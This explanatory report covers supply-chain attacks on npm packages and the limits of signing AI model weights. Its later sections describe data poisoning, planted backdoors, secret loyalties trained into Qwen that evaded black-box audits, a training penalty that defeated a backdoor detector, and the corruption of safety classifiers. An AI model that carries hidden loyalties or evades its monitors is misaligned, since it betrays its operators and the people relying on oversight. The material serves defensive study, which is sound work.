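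Outside researchers reported the attack at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last upload. TanStack had no alerts of its own. The malware was a worm that stole credentials from computers that installed it and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official client library of the AI developer Mistral AI. The attack also led to OpenAI's second certificate rotation. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim, though Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

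### Did the packages meet Level 3?

Kurmi of StepSecurity, which is credited with discovering the attack, wrote that the packages had valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations. Unit 42 wrote the same and called this the first documented case of a worm publishing such packages. If they were right, an attacker had defeated the highest build level in the table.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build platform met only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent a build from putting false entries in a cache that another build uses, influencing a later build in any other way, or reaching the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs the provenance. The TanStack attacker did all of these things, and the project argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route.

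The project is right about that. The specification contained these rules before the attack, and they describe the weaknesses the attacker used. The attack is good evidence that the platform did not meet Level 3, whatever the early reports said.

An attestation names the build service, but the customer has to find out separately which SLSA level that service meets. Two security companies that had studied the attack closely got the level wrong, so most customers would probably do no better. The SLSA project suggests that a verifier could check the records for a release and publish one signed result. This would spare each customer the work, but everyone would have to trust the verifier.

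Moving to Level 3 also changes whom the customer has to trust. On GitHub, developers reach it by handing the build to a shared workflow that they did not write. As the project acknowledges, this shifts some of the power to corrupt the build from individual developers to whoever controls the shared workflow.

Level 3 also would not have fixed the first mistake, which was running a stranger's code with the repository's privileges. The SLSA project says that this is outside the specification's scope and that attackers can use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials. It also acknowledges that provenance cannot show whether the code that ran was the code the publisher meant to run. If an attacker gets malicious code into the source, even a perfectly isolated build service will compile it and accurately record the build.

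### Red Hat: an attestation that named the wrong branch

On 1 June 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of packages from Red Hat, a large supplier of business software. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) counts 32 affected packages, which were components of one of the company's web consoles. Red Hat traced the attack to a GitHub account that attackers had compromised through a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code and had used from 29 May. It found that no product builds had included the malicious versions, and closed the incident on 17 June.

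Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, examined why npm had accepted the packages. Red Hat required reviews for changes to the main branch. The attacker left that branch alone and created temporary branches, each with a fake release workflow that had the same filename as the real one. The nine branches Proulx recovered had existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

That was long enough because npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch or what the workflow did. An optional GitHub setting lets a project restrict publishing to chosen branches. Proulx could not see Red Hat's configuration but thinks the company had not used this setting, because the uploads succeeded.

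The attestations were accurate, and one of them contained the evidence needed to stop the attack. It records that the package came from a branch called oidc-61fff775. npm has deleted the package, but the entry remains in Sigstore's public log. A customer whose policy accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the package, but nobody's software checked the branch.

### AsyncAPI: the right branch, with the wrong code on it

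AsyncAPI is an open-source project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. AsyncAPI's *Shai-Hulud* describes how the project revoked its npm tokens after an earlier attack. By July 2026 the project was using trusted publishing instead, and on 14 July an attacker used that system to publish five malicious versions of four AsyncAPI packages.

The attack began with the same mistake TanStack had made. A workflow meant to preview changes to AsyncAPI's documentation ran a stranger's code with access to the repository's secrets. A contributor had proposed a fix in May, but the maintainers had not yet adopted it. The attacker gained control of asyncapi-bot, an automated account with administrator rights across the project, and used it to add malicious code directly to the branches from which AsyncAPI makes releases. The project's workflows then built and published the code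 automatically.

AsyncAPI states that the attacker's code stole the bot's credential during the preview job. Microsoft (2026) gives the same explanation in its overview of the attack but is more cautious when discussing the evidence. The logs show that the preview job processed the malicious code and that someone later used the bot's account, but according to Microsoft they "do not establish how the credential was obtained". The theft during the preview job is therefore a strong inference.

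By 06:09 UTC, the maintainers had found the malicious pull request, which the attacker had hidden among dozens of spam requests, and realised that someone had exploited the known flaw. But the bot's credential still worked, and malicious packages appeared from 07:10 to 08:30. The maintainers revoked the credential at 08:40, and npm removed the final packages at 11:18.

In the AsyncAPI attack, even the branch was correct. Microsoft found that the attestations accurately named AsyncAPI's repositories, commits (the recorded changes to the source) and workflows, although nobody at AsyncAPI had authorised those commits. A Level 3 platform would have built the same malware, because no build had interfered with another, and the same is true of the Red Hat attack. The SLSA project's reply therefore addresses the TanStack attack but not the two that followed.

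Trusted publishing had removed the stored npm tokens, as intended, but in both later cases an attacker with a GitHub credential could publish to npm without a stored token.

GitHub had already begun to address the mistake that TanStack and AsyncAPI shared. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) released a new version of the component that workflows use to fetch source code, which by default blocks the common ways of fetching a stranger's unreviewed code into a privileged workflow. GitHub planned to extend this to older versions on 16 July, two days after the attack on AsyncAPI. TanStack stopped using the trigger and switched off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

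### Which checks would have caught the attacks

SLSA now has a separate "Source Track", which covers who made a change to the source, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether rules protected the branch. A customer who required these records could have rejected the Red Hat and AsyncAPI packages. The records would not have helped with TanStack, because its maintainers had accepted the source changes in the normal way and the malware came from the cache.

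| Check | TanStack | Red Hat | AsyncAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid attestation from the official repository | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Expected workflow filename | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Built from a release branch | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Source change accepted through a pull request | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Release job finished successfully | Fails | Not reported | Not reported |

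The last check is for packages published from failed jobs. Both TanStack jobs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm while they were running. The SLSA project says an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying attestations do not check whether a job succeeded. TanStack called itself lucky that the malware broke its tests. If the tests had passed, the publishing step would have run as usual, and TanStack thinks the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

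The packages also looked odd. Kurmi compared one with its clean predecessor and found that the download had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes and contained a large file that was not on the package's list of contents. Unit 42 found that a file in a Red Hat package had grown from about 200 kilobytes to more than four megabytes. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) reports that the Red Hat releases did not match their source repositories.

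Size was a poorer guide at AsyncAPI, where the attacker put only a small loader in each package that later downloaded the rest of the malware, about eight megabytes. The commits were more suspicious. Raj and Misal (2026), in *How Unprotected Release Branches Let Attackers Compromise AsyncAPI*, found that they were unsigned and gave the author's name as "Your Name", the placeholder in a configuration example. A rule requiring signed commits from known developers would have blocked them, unless the attacker had also stolen a developer's signing key or used the bot's administrator rights to turn the rule off.

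An independent rebuild from source would have exposed the TanStack packages, whose source was clean, but it would have reproduced AsyncAPI's malware exactly.

Customers could also have avoided AsyncAPI's malicious packages by waiting. npm removed the last of them about four hours after the first appeared, so a computer set to ignore packages less than a day old would not have installed them. Microsoft recommends an npm setting that does this. Waiting works when somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, as outside researchers did at TanStack and AsyncAPI. A day's wait would not have helped against Orion's backdoor, which nobody found for months.

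## What does a signature on model weights prove?

Anyone who opened AsyncAPI's malicious commits could have seen that something was wrong. Reviewers can't check an AI model this way, because its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code. Developers can still sign the weights, and a valid signature shows a customer that the files are the ones the developer signed. It doesn't show whether training gave the model the behaviour the developer intended.

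### One signature for many files

Besides the weights, a model release usually contains a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format for signing all these files together. The model publisher's software hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged (Maruseac, Wickens et al., *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

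The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends this format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that if every file had its own signature, customers would have to collect and check them all, and files from different versions could be mixed. For example, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would be valid. Separate hashes are still useful inside the manifest because a computer can calculate them in parallel, which saves time on very large models, and a customer who needs only some of the files can check only those.

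To check a release, the customer first decides whose signatures to accept. The customer's software then verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes each file, and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. CoSAI advises doing this right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

Publishers can manage their signing keys with a certificate authority, a self-signed certificate, a bare key pair, or Sigstore's short-lived certificates. These options don't offer equal protection. With a self-signed certificate, no outside authority has confirmed the publisher's name, so the customer needs some other reason to believe the certificate is genuine.

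### A release with three files

The toy signature scheme from earlier can also sign a release of several files. Its hash is the remainder when the sum is divided by 33, its private key is 7 and its public key is 3.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12, 20, 6 | 5 |
| Tokenizer | 9, 15 | 24 |
| Configuration | 30, 11 | 8 |

The manifest is the list 5, 24, 8. These add up to 37, so the manifest's own hash is 4, and the publisher signs it:

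4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The customer's computer works out 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the manifest. It then hashes the three files, gets 5, 24 and 8, and accepts the release.

Suppose someone swaps the tokenizer for one containing 9 and 16. Its hash is 25, but the manifest lists 24, so the check fails. The attacker could change the manifest to list 25, but then the manifest's hash would be 5 while the signature still gave 4. A matching signature would be 5⁷ mod 33, or 14, and computing it requires the private key.

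Now suppose that the publisher forgets to list the configuration file. The manifest is then 5, 24. Its hash is 29, and the signature is 29⁷ mod 33, or 17. An attacker can rewrite the configuration, and the signature and both listed hashes will still match. The customer will notice if the checking program rejects files that the manifest doesn't list, but not if it ignores them. CoSAI suggests that the websites hosting models could reject such files.

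Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that an attacker could replace a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message. The new prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. If a release keeps its system prompt in a file outside the manifest, the attacker can replace it without changing the signed weights. The attackers who put their own settings into the ScreenConnect program exploited the same kind of gap.

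### Adoption since 2025

Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the OpenSSF project, which released version 1.0 of its signing tool on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a model is often not the one that deploys it. People who download a model from a public website cannot tell whether it matches what came out of training. In June 2025 the project published the signature format as a specification that other tools could follow.

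NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. One of the signed models it shows is Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers check these signatures with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they are the files Meta trained.

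NVIDIA also tells customers to download its certificate from the catalogue's servers, so someone who took over those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer would be safer with a copy of the certificate obtained earlier or by another route.

NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and that signing, and recommends signing both when training ends and just before publication. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training system sign each model automatically with a short-lived certificate. Sigstore's public log would then expose a rogue insider who released a model in the company's name.

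CoSAI also favours short-lived certificates because thieves can steal long-lived keys. It wrongly cites SolarWinds as an example of such theft, but SolarWinds signed the altered program itself. A developer whose training data contained a backdoor would likewise sign the resulting model, and a short-lived certificate would not prevent this.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. At level 1, a signature links the model's contents to the publisher's identity. At level 2, publishers link their signatures together so a customer can trace a model back to the earlier model it was made from. At level 3, publishers add signed statements about how they trained and tested the model, and the customer's software checks these against a policy.

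When CoSAI's paper appeared in September 2025, the OpenSSF tool supported level 1, and signed provenance was planned for later versions. Even at level 3, the customer must still trust the publisher to tell the truth. A publisher can sign a false test score, though the signature makes it hard to deny signing it. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

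### How training differs from a software build

To produce a model, a developer needs data, training code, a machine-learning framework, and often an existing model to start from. Maruseac and colleagues compared this process with a software build and concluded that the supply risks are "mostly the same". Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list similar risks: an attacker may replace the finished model, or the developer may have trained it with a vulnerable framework or on poisoned data. Although the risks are similar, several of the checks that protect software don't carry over to models.

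| | Software build | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | Source code, which people can review | Often trillions of tokens of data, far more than people can read |
| Inherited parts | Libraries | A base model, which can bring along behaviour from its own training |
| Result | A program that experts can take apart | Weights that experts can interpret only in part |
| Repeating the process | With preparation, a second build can match the first exactly | A second run usually gives different weights |

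The last row matters because a second build on a clean machine would have exposed the backdoor in Orion. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training is not normally repeatable, so auditors may struggle to rule out foul play. Developers could record the weights, data and random seeds at every step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. Repeating the training exactly would also not help if the data were poisoned.

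Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. It has already happened outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which then let users get past the model's safety guardrails. If DeepSeek had signed R1, the signature check would still have passed, because the weights came from DeepSeek's own training run.

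Developers also train new models on text written by older ones. Like Thompson's compiler, a model with a hidden behaviour might pass it to its successor, even through text that appears unrelated to the behaviour. Experiments have shown this transfer, known as subliminal learning, but only between models that share the same base model.

Signing works well against what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and substitutes it for the genuine weights. They consider signed hashes the most promising defence. But the weights keep changing during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

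Meiklejohn and colleagues propose extending signing to the data, so that publishers could prove certain facts about the datasets they used. This would help an investigator trace a poisoned model to its source, but a customer would still need some way to discover that the data was poisoned.

### How few documents an attacker needs

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The number needed did not grow with the training data.

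Those 250 poisoned documents made up a tiny share of the data. Banerjee and Aarne put their average length at 1,150 tokens, for a total of 287,500. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. About one in 900,000 of those tokens would be poisoned.

Filtering the data makes the attack harder, but perhaps not hard enough. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. For 250 to survive, the attacker has to plant

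250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents

Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the poison would still be only about 0.0003% of the data. They assume that 250 surviving documents would be enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, and that the filter never discards good data. In practice, a filter that strict would probably discard a lot of good data, and the model would perform worse.

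Outsiders who poison public data can't be sure that a developer will collect their documents or keep them. Poisoning is easier for an insider with access to the datasets, usually smaller and private, that developers use to fine-tune a model after its main training. The insider can study the developer's data filter and write examples to get past it. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to produce, and the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

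### Training a secret loyalty into Qwen

A simple backdoor connects a fixed trigger to a fixed response. A secret loyalty is a model's broader, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow secret loyalties into three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from China, and then tested whether auditors could find them.

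The model favoured one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that could benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Lamerton and Roger trained it on 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the intended behaviour, and others taught it to refuse when the user held different views or another politician stood to benefit.

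The training worked about equally well at every model size. The models showed the loyalty in roughly 70% of new conversations where it was supposed to appear. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. Their answers to ordinary questions hardly changed.

The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five techniques with hand-written prompts, such as asking the model directly or starting its answer for it, and collected 30 answers from each model with each technique. They also used Petri, an AI agent that conducts audits on its own.

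| What the auditors knew | Detection with hand-written prompts | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| The circumstances that activated this one | 0% | No clear difference |
| Whom it served, but not the circumstances | 0–17%, depending on model and technique | No clear difference |
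| Both | A check on a known loyalty, not a realistic audit | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

Knowing whom the loyalty served helped more than knowing when it appeared. Asking the middle-sized model directly gave the best result, 17%, or five answers out of 30. Even the last row is less encouraging than it looks, because the untrained models also gave some loyal-looking answers when the auditors pushed them hard. The smallest untrained model did so in 70% of audits, more often than its trained counterpart.

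Comparing results across politicians gives a clearer signal. Lamerton and Roger repeated the hand-written audit of the middle-sized model with four other names. The model showed loyal behaviour in 18% of answers about the right politician and 4–8% of answers about the others. An auditor who suspects a particular person can therefore test the suspicion. Without a suspect, an auditor checking 100 people in 50 sets of circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would need 100,000 conversations.

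These were small tests of one kind of loyalty, and auditors who can examine the weights may do better. But the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own, and the researchers think a well-funded attacker could fix this.

The loyalty also took far more training than a simple backdoor. The middle-sized model needed fewer than 900 examples to learn to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger every time. Loyalties like this one may need tens of thousands of examples, which would give a defender much more to find, so the figure of 250 documents should not be applied to them.

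### Catching the poison in the data

Lamerton and Roger had more success looking for the loyalty in the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, with the poisoned ones making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 56–65% of the intended conversations. The researchers then took 100 random conversations from each mixture and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each one was.

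Haiku gave its highest rating to seven conversations from the strongest mixture, and five of them were poisoned. For the weaker mixtures, three of five and one of three top-rated conversations were poisoned. The numbers are tiny, but a single poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation, and the auditors who questioned the finished models had mostly found nothing.

Sampling works only when the poison is fairly common. If 3.125% of conversations are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is

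1 − 0.96875¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

or 96%. If one document in 900,000 is poisoned, the chance is about one in 9,000. The monitor would have to read the whole dataset, and a small rate of false alarms would then produce a very large number of them. Haiku's task was also fairly easy because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged harmful acts. Attackers who used a method like Phantom Transfer would not leave such obvious signs.

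### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A customer who receives the weights can inspect them for hidden behaviour as well as test the model's responses. The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. The other works backwards to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, which takes more computing power but generally worked better.

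In one round on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. The evaluators then tested the detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and in the worst case the results were roughly no better than guessing. An attacker might therefore accept a less reliable backdoor to improve the chance of hiding it.

Clean models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which a detector can mistake for a backdoor. Even when a detector finds a real backdoor, nobody can yet remove it with certainty.

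Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner first has the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that it will repeat fragments of the poisoned data it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a different backdoor and found only one relevant passage among 512. That test covered only the first step and one backdoor, so the full scanner may do better.

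In the largest recent test, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for but not what triggered it. Their most successful method was to try about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, and rank them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

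That is encouraging, but the researchers had put the true trigger on the list. A real defender might not think of a trigger several words long. One backdoor had no special trigger and made the model negative about a certain person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor. But they noticed that some backdoored models became unusually easy to misuse in general, or scored differently on a test of truthfulness, which could make a defender suspicious.

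Two studies from November 2026 tried to find backdoors by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), the backdoor made a small Gemma model write code that contacted the wrong internet address. A program wrote a one-page summary of how the weights had changed, listing the words most affected by the change. An AI reviewer read this summary and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

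The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the hidden change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. At these rates, if a customer received 1,000 updates and one had a backdoor, the reviewer would raise about 22 false alarms and have an 85% chance of flagging the backdoored one. A military customer might be able to manage that workload, provided that people investigate every alarm.

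The method found none of 48 backdoors planted with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training small added matrices, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Running the model on six example tasks and comparing its likely answers with the original's worked better. With that information, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 LoRA ones. Bulut's main model had only 270 million parameters, and nobody tried to evade the method.

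Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested whether attackers could evade a method for detecting backdoors. The method looks for tokens to which the fine-tuned weights have become unusually sensitive, using a few clean models for comparison. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the token it ranked first was part of the trigger. Khilar then added a penalty during the poisoned training that discouraged this change in sensitivity. The method failed on every model trained this way, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy did not fall.

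Both methods also need a trustworthy copy of the original model for comparison. A customer can't make that comparison if the company releases only the finished model.

### What the theory rules out

If a model's hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a valid digital signature from the attacker's private key, testers could try inputs for years without triggering it, because they would need the key to make such a signature. Someone who examined the model's weights might still notice that the model was checking signatures.

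In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in some models and proved that nobody could detect it with a realistic amount of computing power, even with full access to the weights. The proof covers two simple kinds of two-layer neural network whose first layer is filled with random numbers. It assumes that computers cannot efficiently solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse PCA, which both involve finding a hidden pattern in what looks like random noise.

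Khilar describes later work that extended the result. Choudhary and colleagues extended it to existing image-recognition models. Bogdanov and colleagues found a class of deeper networks in which some backdoors stay hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. Neither result covers today's large language models, but they make it unwise to assume that a good enough scanner would catch every backdoor.

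All these proofs assume that the attacker can set the weights directly. Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison the data is in a weaker position, because the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples. If the trigger is too hard to learn, as a valid signature presumably would be, the attack fails. If the model can learn it, an auditor with the weights should in principle be able to reconstruct it. Khilar regards the 14 successful recoveries as an example of this, although the failures on the penalised models show that auditors may not always manage it in practice.

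A customer who trusts the developer but worries about its data has some reason to hope that an audit will find a backdoor. A clean audit is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor if the attacker might be the developer or an insider who controls the weights.

### Why some researchers call the threat addressable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues that defenders have an advantage because a loyalty always serves somebody. Auditors can list the people, companies and states most likely to corrupt a model, and test whether it treats any of them differently from similar ones. Lamerton and Roger's comparison of five politicians supports this. But the loyalties researchers have built so far are narrow. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the position paper, it is still an open question whether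 anyone can train a broader one, in which the model decides when and how to help.

Examining a model's internal activity may also help. In experiments with deliberately backdoored models, simple probes of this activity detected when a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. Using the probes did not require knowing the trigger. Nobody has shown that they work against an attacker who trains the model to evade them.

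Banerjee and Aarne doubt that any single defence will be enough, and recommend four together: protecting the computers used for training, auditing the data, auditing the model, and controlling what the model can do once it is in use. For the last, operators assume the model may be compromised, so they limit it to narrow tasks, isolate it from other systems and monitor its output. Banerjee and Aarne call all four defences underdeveloped, and want the US government to organise attack exercises against AI developers, publish security standards, share information about threats and fund research.

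A model's monitor is often an AI model too, and an attacker with access to the training systems could corrupt both. According to the research agenda, Bowers and colleagues found in 2026 that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. The agenda therefore advises governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test.

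## Who vouches for the models that armed forces use?

Armed forces get many of their AI models from commercial developers, often through a defence contractor or a cloud provider. Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Several organisations may handle a model before a soldier uses it. Any of them could sign it, but how much assurance a signature gave would depend on the checks its signer had made.

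### Claude's route to the Pentagon

A lawsuit has made one of these routes public in some detail. In March 2026 the AI developer Anthropic sued the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains how Anthropic's Claude models reach military computers. Much of this account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic has an interest in the case, but the government did not rebut the declaration and relied on part of it.

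A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025, Claude also received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified information. These approvals cover the company and the systems that run its models, so they are not evidence that a particular set of weights is free of backdoors.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic gives each model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model's security and behaviour before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

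Once a model is in use, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model, according to Ramasamy. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude the way a software maker patches a program. It has to train a complete replacement, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test that model too.

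A genuine model can also be the wrong version for a customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this. A signature check would have accepted that version because Anthropic had made it. To catch such a mix-up, a customer's software also needs a list of the releases approved for each use.

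### Who could sign at each transfer

Judge Lin described the testing without mentioning a signature on the model files, so her order leaves it unclear whether Anthropic signs Claude Gov, whether the Pentagon checks such a signature, and whether the testers sign what they approve. The table lists who could sign a model like this one and what is known from the order and the Pentagon's purchasing guidance.

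| Transfer | Who could sign | What the signer could have checked | What the order and guidance show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hands over the model | The developer | The files came from its own training run and passed its own tests | Anthropic supplies the model; signing practice not described |
| A contractor or cloud provider prepares it | The contractor or provider | The developer's signature, and any settings, software or training added since | Cloud providers test Claude's security; signing practice not described |
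| The government tests it | The testing office | How these exact files behaved in its tests | The Pentagon tests each new Claude model; signing practice not described |
| Staff move it to a classified or disconnected network | Whoever approves the transfer | The files match the ones the testers approved | Signing practice not described |
| A unit installs it | The office responsible for the system | The release matches the approved one and works on the unit's hardware | No clear requirement for a record linking the weights, data and settings |

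These signatures are easiest to compare if everyone signs the same files, but a contractor may have to change the files. For example, a computer in a vehicle may not have enough memory for the original model, so the contractor stores the weights less precisely. In the toy release from earlier, the weights were 12, 20 and 6, and their hash was 5. Rounding each weight to the nearest 5 gives 10, 20 and 5. These add up to 35, so the new hash is 2.

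The developer's signed manifest lists a hash of 5, but the contractor's rounded weights have a hash of 2, so the check fails although nobody has done anything wrong. The contractor can sign a new manifest that lists 2, but the vehicle's computer then relies on the contractor's signature instead of the developer's. An inspector could confirm the change by rounding the developer's signed weights in the same way and checking that the hash is 2. That would not work if the contractor had fine-tuned the model on military data, because a second training run usually gives different weights.

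In either case, tests of the original model are only indirect evidence about the changed one. The testing office should therefore test the final version and sign its files. It also needs a way to withdraw its approval later. On a disconnected network, someone has to bring in the withdrawal notice by hand, as with the model.

### A targeting system and a flight planner

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examines whether Pentagon guidance tells program offices to keep the records that such checks need. Program offices are the teams that buy and maintain military systems. For custom software, they normally follow a set of rules called the Software Acquisition Pathway, along with many related instructions.

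Lugo and Davis invented two programs and traced each through the pathway's planning phase. One was an AI system that combined imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It ran near the front line, where connections are unreliable. The other was a conventional program that calculated fuel-efficient flight routes from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions. Comparing the two helped separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the guidance.

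Guidance on five concerns was rated as explicit, partial or absent. For the flight planner, the guidance was generally adequate on all five. For the targeting system, it was explicit only on testing.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | How to record the data's origin, version and labelling quality |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, though the AI-specific advice is in separate documents that an office might miss |
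| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Maintenance | Partial | When to retrain the model or approve it again |
| Human oversight | Partial | What an office must show about human control before development begins |

The difference in traceability matters most for signing. Ordinary version control was enough for the flight planner because it records which code and libraries went into each release. The targeting system's behaviour also depends on its training data, weights and configuration, and the guidance does not clearly require a record that links them all. If the system recommended the wrong target, investigators might not know whether someone had exploited the code, poisoned the data or altered the model. They might also not know which earlier release was safe to restore.

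A signed manifest would solve part of this problem by tying the weights to the configuration and software released with them. Linking the weights to their training data would require a separate record from whoever trained the model.

The maintenance rating also suggests that, without a clear rule for when a changed model needs fresh approval, an office might treat a newly trained model as an ordinary software update and skip tests it needs. A 2025 White House budget office memorandum recommends that agencies keep their own test data. It also supports contract terms that require a new version to meet set standards before use and allow the agency to return to an old one. But it does not specify how much a model's performance must change before someone has to act.

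The study is limited because both programs were imaginary and one person, the author with experience in defence purchasing, assigned all the ratings. Lugo and Davis studied written guidance, and a careful program office may already keep records that the guidance does not require. They also warn that their findings may apply less to simpler deployments, such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models.

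One proposal would create a separate branch of the pathway for AI and require records linking data to weights. Its proponents note that partner countries have used American purchasing practice as a reference for their own reforms, so changes to it could affect allied forces too.

### What Congress has ordered

Congress addressed AI security in two sections of the US defence authorization act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy for securing AI. The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides malicious code in a saved model file. It must also set standards for testing and auditing AI systems to protect them from unauthorised changes.

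The same section required the Pentagon to review its existing practice and report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. Congress wanted the report to identify security gaps and assess the risks of unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern".

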